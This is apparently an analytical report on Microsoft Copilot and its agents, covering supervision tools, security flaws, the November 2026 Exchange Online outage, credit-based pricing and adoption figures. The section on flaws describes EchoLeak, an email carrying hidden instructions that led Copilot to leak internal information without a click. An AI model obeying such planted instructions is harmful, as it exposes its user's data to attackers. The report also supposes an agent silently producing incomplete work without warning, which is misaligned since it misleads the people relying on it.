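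Comparing agents to employees is useful because it suggests familiar precautions, such as narrow access and good records. The comparison works less well at scale, because thousands of agents may run on the same model and share a weakness, while dishonest employees are usually separate problems. An agent can also send a hundred wrong emails before an administrator has read the first, so being able to stop it helps only if a person or another program notices the problem in time.

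Customers also depend heavily on Microsoft's records to check what its agents have done. The AI Transparency Initiative, which Microsoft launched at Ignite with 40 organisations, could reduce that dependence. Its members plan to build open standards for checking what AI models do. Microsoft will also expand its role in the Agent Standards Initiative at NIST, the US government's standards institute. With a common standard, an outside auditor could examine a Copilot agent and a competitor's agent in the same way. These standards were still only planned in November, so they add little to the case for trusting Copilot now.

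Perception, a security system made of agents, became generally available at Ignite. Security departments traditionally have a red team that attacks the company's own systems and a blue team that detects attacks. Perception has agents for both jobs, plus a green team of agents that fixes the problems they find. It should help companies test their defences more often than they could with people alone. But because agents that can repair a system can also break it, Perception needs the same supervision as other agents.

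### Flaws that exposed data

Copilot has had security flaws of its own, apart from files that customers shared too widely.

In 2025 researchers at Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Copilot that they called EchoLeak. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions for Copilot, and Copilot could leak internal information without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers.

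EchoLeak also shows the limits of permission checks. These checks keep Dana's Copilot out of other people's private folders, but it is supposed to read her own files. If an attacker takes control of it with a malicious email, they can try to get everything she is allowed to see. A company therefore has to control where an agent can send information as well as what it can read.

Early in 2026 a coding error let Copilot Chat summarise some emails that companies had labelled confidential and blocked Copilot from using. Microsoft fixed this error centrally too. It was less serious than a leak to an outsider, but it affected a control that cautious companies rely on.

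In both cases customers had no software to install. This is an advantage of a cloud service, because companies can take months to update their own machines. But when everything runs centrally, a defect can also reach most customers at once.

### What failed on 12 November

Exchange Online holds an organisation's email and calendars in Microsoft 365. When someone opens Outlook, the connection first goes to a gateway server, which directs it to the right place. On Thursday 12 November 2026, these gateways began to fail. Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the failures to a previously unnoticed defect in Windows. The defect was specific to a configuration that Exchange Online used and was not in the standard version of Windows.

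The bug had arrived in July, in an update that Microsoft built for the gateways. The update passed its load tests and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). The fault was in how the servers handled locks. A lock lets one task at a time use something that several tasks share, while the others wait. When too many tasks waited for the same lock, the gateways ran out of processing power and memory. Newer machines were affected more because they have more processor cores, so more tasks competed at once. Microsoft had concentrated its load tests on weaker machines with fewer cores, so it missed the problem.

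The defect then surfaced because the gateways had less capacity than usual and had taken on traffic from Teams while North American offices were at their busiest. Microsoft regards that combination as normal, and without the defect the servers should have handled it.

When one server stopped responding, the system moved its traffic to healthy servers. That is usually the right response, but here it overloaded those servers and triggered the same defect in them. At the worst point, more than four in five gateway servers were unresponsive.

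The table gives the main events in Coordinated Universal Time. It combines Microsoft's account of the outage with the company's public posts. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026) summarise the account, and Millward's *Microsoft Works To Address Massive Outage Across Copilot, Teams* (2026) collected the posts on the day.

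| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Microsoft begins to roll out the faulty update |
| 12 November, about 01:20 | Teams traffic moves to the gateways that Exchange Online uses |
| 12 November, 16:20 | The outage begins |
| 12 November, 17:54 | Microsoft first posts on X about trouble with mailboxes |
| 13 November, 16:10 | The main disruption ends |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

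The main disruption therefore lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, though some customers had partial access during that time.

Microsoft couldn't fix the November outage by undoing its latest change, as it had in June. On 11 June a new release stopped people from reaching Copilot Chat, and Microsoft restored the previous version within about an hour of its first public post, according to Millward (2026) in *Microsoft Confirms Second Copilot Outage This Month*. In November the faulty code was months old, so engineers had to find it before writing an update that returned it to its earlier state. A great many servers were affected, and each had to be restarted once before the update and once after. Those that came back too early failed again under the waiting traffic.

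Microsoft's two reports differ on one point. The preliminary report of 15 November attributed the loss of nearly 14 per cent of capacity to an unrelated issue the day before, while the final report attributes it to planned maintenance. This doesn't change the main cause, but it makes the outage look more avoidable, since a company chooses when to do maintenance.

### Who lost what

Most Exchange Online users couldn't open their mailboxes, and most had email delays. Because so many organisations run on Microsoft 365, the effects reached beyond offices. The outage disrupted police emergency calls and court operations, according to the Associated Press's *Microsoft outage shows the risks of relying on a single technology provider* (2026).

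ABC News' *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (2026) lists many of the organisations that issued notices. Austin's city employees couldn't send or receive email, and Cambridge University had trouble with email, calendars and SharePoint. The UK's National Health Service called the effect disruptive but said staff were working to keep critical services and appointments going. Anthropic reported that the outage affected some services involving Claude.

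News reports often said the outage affected 74 countries. Heer (2026), in *The Microsoft Outage Is a Warning for the World*, traces that figure to Downdetector, a website that collects user complaints. The count is a reasonable sign that the problem was global, but it doesn't measure how many people lost service.

The summary of Microsoft's final report states that no mail was lost, but the body records that some messages to consumer mailboxes expired and went back to their senders as undeliverable. Nobody had used these mailboxes for at least 30 days, so the harm was probably small. Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages.

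Teams recovered sooner than Exchange Online because Microsoft could move Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive to other gateways, but couldn't move Exchange Online on the necessary scale. Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage, so many people who had no email could still talk to their colleagues.

### Whether Copilot and its agents stopped

Microsoft said that during the November outage most users couldn't start the Copilot desktop app or load the web version, and that most prompts failed or timed out. This made Copilot less useful than Teams during the outage, although Microsoft would soon present Copilot as the place where work starts.

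Cowork's failure was less obvious because it might still respond, even though it couldn't reach mail, files or calendar data in Exchange Online. For a tool that does work on someone's behalf, a partial failure like this can be worse than a complete one. If Dana had asked for her renewal letter that Thursday, Cowork might have found the pricing spreadsheet in OneDrive but missed every complaint in her inbox. Without a clear warning that it couldn't read her email, she could have received a polished letter that ignored the customer's complaints.

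Autopilot had not yet reached Frontier customers when the outage happened, so its performance in an outage remained untested. It would probably have had trouble, since it depends on Outlook, Teams and Work IQ.

Some of the tools for supervising agents also had problems. Administrators may have been unable to open the Microsoft 365 admin centre, where companies manage users and services. Some people couldn't reach Purview's portal, and the outage affected its audit searches and data-leak prevention tools. Changes to Purview policies may have taken effect late. Defender failed intermittently and was slower than usual to remove malicious emails after delivery.

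Microsoft doesn't list Agent 365 or Entra among the affected services, so there is no evidence that the registry failed or that agents lost their identities. But a company needs more than a registry to control an agent. If an agent had misbehaved that afternoon, its administrator might have struggled to look up what the agent had done.

### When work and workers share one layer

Email outages are an old problem, and companies have ways of coping with them. Employees can phone customers, work on documents saved on their laptops or use other websites. The UK Supreme Court received no email during the outage, but its online portal and contact forms still worked.

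An agent inside Microsoft 365 has far fewer alternatives. It reads the mailbox, runs on Microsoft's servers and sends its results through Outlook or Teams. When the service fails, the company can lose access to the work, the agent doing it and some records of what the agent had done. A company that had cut staff because agents handled the routine work would also have fewer people to take over.

Recovery could also cause problems. Suppose Dana's Autopilot has to remind colleagues who haven't answered within a day. They reply during the outage, but their emails wait in a queue. When the agent starts again, it may send reminders to people who answered hours ago. Dana would realise that email had been down, but the agent would need to be told or have a rule for checking. Agents could also make recovery harder if thousands of them retried failed requests at once, since waiting traffic overwhelmed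 servers as they restarted in November.

The comparison with an operating system is partly unfavourable to Copilot. A Windows crash usually stops only one PC, whereas a failure in a shared cloud service can disrupt many users at once. Windows can also fail on a large scale, as it did in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million PCs. But an employee with a working Windows PC can still open a local Word file when Microsoft's cloud is down.

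The November outage also showed that Copilot depended on a conventional operating system. Copilot relied on Exchange Online, which relied on gateway servers running Windows, and a defect in the servers' version of Windows stopped most Copilot prompts.

Choosing another assistant would have solved only part of the problem. ChatGPT or Claude, if it was working, could have helped with a document on a laptop, but neither could have read an Exchange mailbox that was offline. Customers already depended on their mailboxes before Copilot existed, and Copilot makes more of their work depend on them.

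In November this extra loss was probably small, because few companies had handed much of their daily work to agents. It will grow if Nadella's pitch succeeds.

### Microsoft's reply

Charles Lamanna, who runs the platform beneath Copilot, apologised directly, writing on X that Microsoft was "deeply sorry" (quoted in Kelly, 2026, *Microsoft 365 outage*). Nadella was less direct on stage the following day. He called the outage a reminder of how important digital infrastructure is for "the dial tone of the world" and said that Microsoft took customers' trust seriously. Several reports described his remarks as an apology, but the passage they quote is closer to an acknowledgement.

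Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and denied that AI was responsible, saying, "This change was not caused by AI tooling." Critics had already connected the outage with the company's enthusiasm for AI. Gongloff (2026), in *Microsoft discovers AI can’t keep the email going*, called it a bad look for Microsoft and its AI layoffs. Heer thought it was too early to blame job cuts or AI-written code, but doubted that a company selling AI tools for programmers could be trusted to judge what part those tools played in its own failure.

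No evidence contradicts Microsoft's denial. Its technical account is more believable because it is detailed and includes embarrassing facts, such as load tests on the wrong hardware. But the denial is about the tools behind the change, so it doesn't settle whether Microsoft had enough experienced engineers to catch the defect in testing or to recover faster. An independent investigation would be more convincing on both points.

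Microsoft first notified customers about 20 minutes after the widespread disruption began, and it plans to improve its automatic notices by the end of 2026, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026). Other promised repairs will continue into 2027, and 365Fanatic notes that some have no date yet.

Microsoft made a similar promise after a Microsoft 365 outage of nearly ten hours on 22 and 23 January. In its notice about that incident, *MO1221364* (2026), the company said it would review how it responds to incidents so that it could resolve future ones faster. The November outage lasted more than twice as long. The circumstances differed, so this doesn't prove that the review achieved nothing, but customers have little reason to assume that the next outage will be short.

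Another incident began on 31 August, and Microsoft didn't declare full recovery until 3 September. Suped's *microsoft 365 outage disrupts exchange online mail flow* (2026) reports that email and search were mostly working again by the second day. Microsoft's preliminary explanation was a fault in an authentication setting that several services shared. Authentication confirms who is signing in, so such a failure could matter even more to agents, which need to sign in before they can do anything.

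Microsoft can reasonably answer that few companies would run their own email more reliably, and that its engineers can repair a fault for everyone at once. That is a good reason to keep email with Microsoft, but companies need further assurances before handing over the work people do with that email. Cowork should stop or give a clear warning when it can't reach a source it needs, and administrators should be able to block agents and read their records even when Exchange Online is down. Customers can test how Cowork handles a missing source by disconnecting a trial mailbox and asking for a summary of it.

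## What was ready in November and what it costs

A company that trusts Microsoft's controls still has to decide whether Copilot is worth the money. The fifth premise of Nadella's pitch is that customers will pay. In November, they could not yet buy some of the parts he described, and Microsoft was changing how it charged for the rest.

### What customers could use

The table shows how far each part had got. It draws mainly on Spataro's Ignite post and what Microsoft wrote about Cowork the same day. For later changes, it relies mostly on Microsoft's 30 November round-up.

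| Part | On 17 November | By early December |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Generally available | No change |
| Today, a view in Home | Private preview | No wider release announced |
| Chat | Generally available | No change |
| Cowork | Generally available since June; task suggestions and some Auto features in Frontier | Edition for a stricter US government cloud due in December |
| Office in Copilot | Generally available | No change |
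| Code | Frontier programme | Not among the listed November releases; due in December |
| Autopilot | Starting to reach Frontier customers | No wider release announced |
| Workspaces | Frontier programme | New features due worldwide in December |
| Work IQ | Generally available | No change |
| Microsoft IQ | Core generally available; business plugins in Frontier | No change |
| Copilot Managed Runtime | Generally available | No change |
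| Agent 365 | Launched in May; Business Analytics in Frontier | Private preview of an "action center" due in December |

Home was further along than Microsoft had promised in September, but Code was slower to arrive. Microsoft expected in September to make Code broadly available "in the coming weeks", Millward reported, and Spataro used the same phrase more than seven weeks later. Office Watch put the release in December. Code doesn't appear in the contents of Microsoft's November round-up, so most employees outside the Frontier programme were probably still waiting for it at the start of December. The delay matters less because Cowork can also build apps, and Microsoft made that feature generally available at Ignite.

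The finished parts let people ask questions, hand over a task, edit the result and host a small app. These are useful, but Autopilot and Workspaces would do the most to change how a company works, and customers couldn't simply buy them. Digital Matters' *Microsoft Ignite 2026 for Small Organizations* (2026) warns small teams not to base their plans on Frontier features.

### Office Watch's count

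Microsoft publishes an official list of Ignite's news, called the Book of News, which had 59 announcements this year. One announcement often mixes a finished feature with several unfinished ones. Office Watch therefore went through every item, split the list into 215 separate features and sorted them by what a customer could use on the day:

- 76 were generally available.
- 8 were available at extra cost.
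- 109 were in preview or limited to the Frontier programme.
- 8 were promised with a date.
- 14 were promised without one.

Customers could therefore use 84 of the features, or 39 per cent. Most of the 76 were not for office workers, since 51 belonged to Azure, Fabric, Foundry, GitHub or the Microsoft IQ platform. The other 25 were for Dynamics 365 customers, IT departments and security teams, as well as people who use Word and Outlook.

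The count is a useful check on a keynote, where "introducing" can mean anything from a finished product to a trial for a few customers. But it gives every feature the same weight, so Office in Copilot counts the same as a minor Azure setting. It also covers the whole conference, where the share was 35 per cent. Eight of the 12 parts in the table above were generally available, at least in their main form, although several of those were already on sale before Ignite.

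The figure of eight features at extra cost is probably too low. Office Watch itself warns that Microsoft rarely states which licence a new Copilot feature needs. Digital Matters checked the same list and found no plan listed for Office in Copilot, one of the week's main releases.

### Licences and Copilot Credits

Microsoft sells Copilot licences at a flat monthly price per employee. It charges separately for much of the work that agents do, and counts that work in Copilot Credits.

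In *Building the system for AI at work*, Spataro (2026) explained the reason to customers. Business software has had a flat price per person for 20 years, but long-running jobs "vary too much for a flat fee to absorb". With only a flat fee, Microsoft would have to overcharge people who ask a few questions a day or lose money on those who give Copilot long jobs.

Customers pay one US cent per credit at the end of the month, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Credits Guide July 2026* (2026). The other prices below come from resellers and the trade press, and Microsoft may have changed the older ones. Webster's *Pay-by-Consumption Is Here. Here’s How You Stay in Control* gives the standard licence price. The reseller Bechtle reported the launch price of Copilot Business, the version for organisations with up to 300 users. The price of prepaid credits is from Ultima's *Microsoft Licensing Update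 November 2025* (2025).

| Purchase | Price | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot licence | $30 per employee a month | Chat, Copilot in the Office programs, ready-made agents such as Researcher, and tools for building agents |
| Copilot Business licence | $21 per employee a month at launch in December 2025 | Much the same, for smaller organisations |
| Copilot Credits, paid after use | $0.01 each | Cowork and other work billed by use |
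| Copilot Credits, prepaid | $200 a month for 25,000 | The same kind of work, at 0.8 cents a credit |

By October, Copilot Business plans ranged from $18 to $32, according to *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing To Dec. 1* (Millward, 2026). Some of those plans include Microsoft 365, but a company that buys Copilot alone also has to pay for its Microsoft 365 subscription.

An employee needs a Copilot licence to open Cowork, and the employer must also turn on usage billing, according to a Microsoft notice reproduced in PUPUWEB's *Copilot Cowork generally available today* (2026). Credits also pay for outside agents' use of Work IQ, the GitHub Copilot harness in Copilot Studio, and long-running features such as Copilot in SharePoint. Code and Autopilot use credits too, even in the Frontier programme, and so do recurring updates in Today.

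How Home is billed is less clear. Millward wrote in September that it is billed by usage, like Code and Autopilot. But the licence covers Chat, so the charge presumably begins when someone in Home hands a job to Cowork. An employee who accepts Auto's suggestion to move from Chat to Cowork is therefore also agreeing to a usage charge for the employer.

The price of a Cowork task depends on the model, how much material it reads, how many times it uses other tools and how long it runs. HubSite 365's *Copilot Cowork* (2026) gives typical figures of 100 to 300 credits for a light task, 400 to 700 for a medium one and more than 700 for a heavy one. Dana's renewal letter, with its three sources, might be a medium task and cost $4 to $7. Auto can reduce the cost by choosing a cheaper model for easy steps.

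The four inputs measure how much work the agent does, not how good the result is. That seems to contradict what Nadella told investors, that this kind of spending is "tied directly to the value these agents deliver". If Cowork reads 50 emails and still gets Dana's price wrong, the letter will cost more than a correct one based on three emails, and running the job again will add to the cost. The arrangement isn't unreasonable, since employers also pay people for their time when work goes badly, but it leaves the customer with the risk of failure.

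### The billing change planned for 2 November

Until this autumn, small firms had to set up usage billing themselves. On 21 September Microsoft told administrators that new purchases of Copilot Business would come with usage billing already on, in a notice that DeltaPulse's *Simplifying AI access* (2026) reproduces. The change would apply from 19 October to firms that buy directly from Microsoft, and from 2 November to those that buy through a partner, a company that resells and often manages Microsoft's services.

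The October change went ahead, but Microsoft postponed the November one, first to 1 December and then, early in November, to some time between January and March 2027. *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing Again, Citing Partner Feedback* (Millward, 2026) reports that Microsoft also promised partners at least 30 days to test the system before it starts. Partners have good reason to want that time because, according to *Copilot Spending Policies* (Heil, 2026), the usage charges appear on their invoices and they are financially responsible for them.

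When a firm buys Copilot Business directly, Microsoft now creates an Azure subscription to bill for usage and a spending policy that limits the charges. The default limit is 4,000 credits, or about $40, per user per month. The firm pays only for the credits it uses, and any existing spending policy stays in place.

Microsoft's example of what 4,000 credits buys in a month is 15 Cowork jobs:

- four rounds of preparation and follow-up for customer meetings
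- four sessions of sorting an inbox
- four reviews of risks to expected sales
- two responses to requests for proposals
- one sales presentation

The example also includes a document twice a year to cover for someone on holiday. The average is roughly 270 credits a job, which is consistent with HubSite 365's figures if most of the weekly jobs are light and the last three are medium. But a user who assigns one medium job every working day would reach the limit in about a week and a half.

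Automatic billing means a firm that wants Cowork no longer has to set up an Azure subscription first. But a firm may buy what looks like a fixed-price product without noticing the usage charges. Heil calculates that 100 users at the default limit could spend $4,000 a month "that nobody explicitly approved". He adds that the policy covers the whole tenant, so buying one new licence can also turn on usage billing for the firm's existing Copilot Business users. The policy doesn't apply to tenants that hold the standard Microsoft 365 Copilot licence.

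Turning the charges off may not be simple. Millward reports that partners can set the limit to zero, but Heil passes on one administrator's report that the admin centre rejected zero and required at least 2,000 credits per user. Heil suggests that a firm create its own policy before buying any licences and leave out employees who don't need usage-billed features.

A different change did take effect on 2 November, when Microsoft began to limit Copilot Chat for employees without a paid Copilot licence. The limits applied first to organisations with up to 2,000 Microsoft 365 seats, then to larger ones a week later. *Microsoft Starts Limiting Copilot Chat Usage For Users Without Paid Licenses* (Millward, 2026) reports that Microsoft doesn't publish the limits, which can vary during the day, and that administrators can't see or adjust them. An employer who relies on the free version therefore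 can't know how much of it staff will get. The limits give Microsoft a way to push customers towards licences as well as credits.

### A monthly bill for 100 people

The illustrative bill below uses Microsoft's recommended method for estimating Cowork's cost, which multiplies the number of users by the number of light, medium and heavy tasks each is likely to run.

Suppose a firm of 100 people buys everyone a Copilot Business licence at $21 each. Sixty employees use only Chat and Copilot in the Office programs. Another 30 each give Cowork ten light tasks a month, at 200 credits a task. The last ten each run ten light tasks, four medium ones at 550 credits and two heavy ones at 1,000, for a total of 6,200 credits per person. The firm pays for credits after use and has no costs for Code, Autopilot, hosted apps or Agent 365. Tax and the Microsoft 365 subscription are extra.

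| Item | Calculation | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | 100 × $21 | $2,100 |
| 60 people who don't use Cowork | No credits | $0 |
| 30 occasional Cowork users | 30 × 2,000 credits × $0.01 | $600 |
| 10 frequent Cowork users | 10 × 6,200 credits × $0.01 | $620 |
| **Total** | | **$3,320** |

Ten people account for half of the usage charges. They would also hit the default limit of 4,000 credits, which would cut their combined cost to $400 and leave some of their work undone. Chris Regan, who runs a company that sells and manages Microsoft services, told Millward that most of his customers stay within what their licences include, but some people use up their quota a week into the month and keep asking for more.

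The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each heavy task took 3,000 credits instead of 1,000, the bill would rise by $400 to $3,720. If all 100 employees reached the default limit, the bill would be $6,100. Microsoft based its June estimates on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, so a firm that has since moved to a different model would need to measure its costs again.

The firm would save the most by buying fewer licences. If only the 40 Cowork users had them, it would pay $2,060, and everyone else would have only the limited free version of Chat. Chris Miller of ATB Technologies, a Microsoft partner, gives clients similar advice. He told CRN that as many as 80 per cent of a customer's users could be wasting their licence. Prepaid credits would save less. If last year's price still applies, five packs would cover the 122,000 credits in this example for $1,000 instead of $1,220, but the firm would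 owe the $1,000 even in a month when it used fewer credits.

If an hour of an employee's time costs the firm $40, the full bill of $3,320 equals 83 hours, or about 50 minutes a month for each employee. That target may be harder to meet than it seems, because only the time left after people have checked Copilot's work should count, and the firm benefits only if they use that time for something worthwhile. Sixty of the 100 employees would also have to save their 50 minutes without using Cowork, or the other 40 would have to make up the difference.

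### Business Analytics in Agent 365

A finance department will want some evidence of those 83 hours before it renews the licences. Microsoft offers Business Analytics for this purpose, a new part of Agent 365 that shows what drives a company's spending on AI and connects it to results. Constantin quotes Nadella as saying, "You can simply think of this as an ERP system of AI usage." ERP, or enterprise resource planning, is software in which a company keeps shared records of its money, orders, stock and staff, so that a manager can see, for example, what an order cost to fill and whether the customer has paid.

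Microsoft (2026) says the change is meant to answer questions companies ask once they have many agents, including what the agents cost and whether they are worth it. A company could use the records to find an agent that produces a nightly report nobody opens, or a team that uses an expensive model for simple jobs.

Business Analytics was still in the Frontier programme in November, and a company needed at least one Microsoft 365 Copilot licence to try it. Simpler figures were generally available to customers with a qualifying Microsoft 365 subscription, showing how many people use an agent, how often it runs, how long it takes and how often it hits an error. The premium features require a licence for Agent 365 or for Microsoft 365 E7, a bundle that includes it. Digital Matters found no price for Agent 365 in the Microsoft pages it read, so a small firm can't easily work out whether the tool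 for controlling its AI spending would pay for itself.

Administrators have simpler tools for controlling costs. In the Microsoft 365 admin centre they can set budgets, alerts and hard caps on credits. Heil notes that the centre's overview updates every four hours, so administrators who check it regularly can catch most runaway spending before the end of the month.

The comparison with ERP is fair for costs, because Microsoft meters every credit, but weaker for results. When a cleaning company buys 200 mops, its ERP system can match the invoice to a delivery that someone counted. Suppose Dana's Autopilot spends $30 in a month keeping track of missed visits, and the customer then renews the £40,000 contract. Business Analytics could show both figures, but the customer might have renewed anyway, perhaps because of the director's 3 per cent offer. To learn what the agent contributed, the company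 would have to compare similar contracts with and without one, which takes longer than reading a dashboard.

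## Customers: paid seats, use and response

Microsoft's sales figures are the most direct evidence on the fifth premise. They show how many customers have decided to pay for Copilot, even though a single company may find it hard to prove that Copilot was worth the money.

### Paid seats in 2026

Microsoft sold Copilot licences to organisations for about two years without revealing how many. On 28 January 2026 it told investors that it had 15 million paid seats (Microsoft, 2026), the first such figure it had given, according to *Microsoft 365 Exceeds 450 Million Commercial Paid Seats* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026). *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026) points out that the figure excludes consumer subscriptions and people who use Copilot Chat at no extra charge. Nadella said companies had "multiples more" of those Chat users.

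The table shows each total Microsoft has given investors since then, as a share of roughly 450 million commercial Microsoft 365 seats.

| Date | Paid Copilot seats | Share of 450 million |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 15 million | 3.3% |
| 29 April | More than 20 million | 4.4% |
| 29 July | More than 30 million | 6.7% |
| 28 October | No figure given | n/a |

Microsoft added about 5 million paid Copilot seats between January and April and about 10 million between April and July, but only about one commercial seat in 15 had a paid Copilot licence in July. The number of commercial seats has also grown. *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) puts it at 470 million in October, which would lower July's share to 6.4 per cent.

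The share looks low partly because the base includes frontline workers, such as shop and warehouse staff, many of whom seldom write a report or open a spreadsheet. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said in April that the base was growing mainly among these workers and small businesses. The share is probably higher among people with desk jobs, but Microsoft doesn't publish that figure.

In October Microsoft stopped giving the total. Nadella told investors on the earnings call, "We think of Copilot as the new OS for work", three weeks before he used the line at Ignite, and then gave growth rates instead (Microsoft, *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Millward (2026) also noted in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that there were no new user numbers.

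Companies tend to repeat favourable figures, so the omission is mildly discouraging. Hood also reported weak sales of E3, a mid-priced Microsoft 365 bundle, and of "stand-alone" products, but did not say whether the latter included the Copilot licence. However, she said that growth in Copilot revenue had accelerated, although that revenue also includes GitHub Copilot and a security product. If Microsoft did add another 10 million seats over the summer, the total would be 40 million, or 8.5 per cent of 470 million.

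Revenue is easier to see than seat numbers, but harder to attribute to Copilot. According to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results, adjusted revenue from commercial Microsoft 365 cloud services rose 18 per cent in a year. Paid seats rose 5 per cent, so average revenue per seat rose about 12 per cent. Hood attributed much of this increase to expensive subscriptions, including Copilot. But the same revenue line includes GitHub Copilot, and Microsoft had scheduled a general price rise for July, according to SAMexpert's *Microsoft's Copilot Reorganisation* (2026).

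At the standard $30 a month, 30 million seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year. The real figure is probably lower, because large buyers usually negotiate discounts and small firms pay less. Even so, customers clearly will pay for Copilot in large numbers. The share of office workers with seats matters more for the operating-system claim, because it affects how many of them other software companies could reach through Copilot.

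### From a licence to a user

A paid seat shows only that an employer has bought a licence. The employee may not have received it yet, may not have opened Copilot, or may have tried it in the first week and then stopped. The biggest customers Nadella named to investors this year were at quite different stages of adoption.

| Customer | People or seats | How Nadella described it | Call |
|---|---|---|---|
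| Accenture | More than 740,000 | Has the seats | April |
| NHS England | 505,000 | Is rolling Copilot out | July |
| EY | 400,000 | Has deployed E7, a bundle that includes Copilot | July |
| Volkswagen | More than 330,000 | Plans to deploy | October |
| KPMG | More than 276,000 | Is expanding its deployment across the workforce | July |
| HSBC | 200,000 | Has committed to the seats | July |

These are serious commitments, since 200,000 licences are too many for an experiment. But Microsoft chose the examples, and three of the six, Accenture, EY and KPMG, advise other companies, so they have a business reason to use the tools their clients ask about. The same is true of several other large buyers Nadella named, such as Infosys, Wipro and Capgemini.

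Paid seats are weaker evidence of demand for Copilot when it is sold in a bundle. E7 went on sale in May, and Microsoft (2026) reported two months later that hundreds of large customers had bought "millions of seats". E7 includes a Copilot licence, so Microsoft very likely counts those seats among the 30 million. If it does, a good part of the summer's growth came from the bundle. Some of those customers will have bought E7 mainly for Copilot, but others may have bought it for the security and identity tools.

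Microsoft describes a customer as having "high usage" when more than 80 per cent of its users are active in a month. In July Nadella said the time needed to reach that level had fallen from months to days, which is a good sign that new customers no longer leave licences unused. But the threshold is low for a product pitched as an operating system. On a plain reading, a firm with 100 licences meets it if 81 people each ask Copilot one question a month.

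Outside research in early 2026 found more hesitation. SAMexpert reports that Forrester concluded most organisations were still piloting Copilot instead of using it widely. Gartner's *Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents* (2026), based on a survey, warns that wide adoption "is not guaranteed" even though many companies prefer Copilot. Forrester's finding may be out of date, because Copilot had about half as many seats then as in July.

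### Microsoft's measures of use

On its October call, Microsoft said Copilot's daily users had risen by nearly 50 per cent in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year. Automated tasks had nearly doubled since July, and user satisfaction was up nearly 20 per cent on the previous quarter. Ninety per cent of requests went through Auto.

None of these figures comes with a starting number, so fivefold growth could mean a rise from 1 million people to 5 million or from 4 million to 20 million. The daily figure is also unclear because Microsoft began merging its consumer and business apps in August, in the middle of the quarter, and Nadella didn't specify whether the count included consumers.

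In April Microsoft (2026) said that weekly engagement with Copilot had reached "the same level as Outlook", and in July it added Teams to the comparison. Microsoft is probably comparing people who already use each product, for example by how many days a week they open it. With 30 million seats against 450 million, Copilot couldn't have as many users as Outlook unless free users made up almost all of the difference. Copilot could therefore be a strong habit for a minority of workers, which would still be an achievement, since few people used it every day a year earlier.

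Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) analyses more than 100,000 Copilot chats and finds that 49 per cent support what it calls cognitive work, such as analysing information and solving problems. That suggests people use Copilot for more than tidying up emails, but it doesn't show whether Copilot's analysis was any good.

### What surveys of workers and companies find

Independent surveys put Copilot among the leading assistants at work without making it the default.

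Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI*, a July 2026 survey of American businesses, found that 45 per cent had approved Copilot or were actively using it, compared with 55 per cent for Google's Gemini and 48 per cent for ChatGPT. Copilot led among companies with 1,000 or more employees, where Microsoft is strongest. However, 36 per cent of the largest companies were open to replacing a main AI platform within a year.

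A survey of workers gives a similar picture. Among people who use AI at work, 47 per cent use Copilot, behind ChatGPT at 73 per cent and Gemini at 55 per cent, according to PYMNTS's *Employees Say Claude Is the AI They Can’t Work Without*. The shares total well over 100 per cent because many people use more than one tool. Copilot's survey figures are far above its 6.7 per cent share of Microsoft 365 seats, mainly because the surveys include companies and workers with the free version, and because PYMNTS counts only people who already use AI at work.

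Copilot does better among people with paid access, where Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* found that it led. Epoch AI thinks this is probably because Copilot is sold alongside Microsoft 365. In the same survey, 76 per cent of people with a subscription from their employer used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, against 38 per cent of people on free versions. Epoch AI cautions that employer subscriptions may lead people to use AI for work, or that employers may buy them for people who already do.

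Recon Analytics figures cited by SAMexpert are less favourable to Copilot, whose share of paying chatbot subscribers fell from 18.8 per cent in July 2025 to 11.5 per cent in January 2026, while ChatGPT held 55.2 per cent. Recon Analytics and Epoch AI probably count different people, which would explain why their results seem to conflict. An employee whose company pays for Copilot may not think of herself as a subscriber. DeskTime (2026), which sells time-tracking software, found that office use of AI was roughly tripling each year, so Copilot's use could have grown even as its share fell.

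DeskTime tracks computer use, so its figures don't depend on what people remember. It recorded office workers spending 14.38 per cent of their AI-tool time in 2026 on Gemini and 8.56 per cent on Claude. TechRadar's *Could ChatGPT suffer Firefox's fate* (2026) uses the word "stalls" for Copilot in its headline. But tracking software usually records which program or website is open. If it logs an hour with the Copilot panel in Word as an hour of Word, it will miss some of the use Microsoft cares about most.

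### When staff prefer another assistant

The surveys are more worrying for Microsoft on users' attachment to Copilot than on its reach. Only 21 per cent of the workers in the PYMNTS survey used Claude, but they reported the strongest connection between AI and doing their jobs well. In *The AI You're Given vs. the AI You Chose*, PYMNTS notes that both tools reached people through work, Copilot as part of Microsoft's software and Claude through research, coding and long documents. Someone who went looking for a tool is likely to value it more than someone who found it already in Word, so part of Claude's lead may come from who its users are.

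Microsoft's own staff show a similar split. The American Bazaar reports that in a survey on Blind, an anonymous forum for workers, 34.8 per cent of the Microsoft employees who answered favoured Claude and 32.2 per cent Copilot. People who post on Blind are hardly a fair sample of Microsoft, and many of them write software, where Claude is especially strong, but they have every opportunity to use Copilot. By comparison, only 8.2 per cent of the Meta employees who answered chose Meta AI, their own company's product.

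Windows Central made a harsher claim, that "virtually no one" inside Microsoft was using Copilot. This deserves less weight because, according to SAMexpert, it rests on a single source. It is also hard to reconcile with the Blind survey, in which nearly a third of respondents from Microsoft preferred Copilot.

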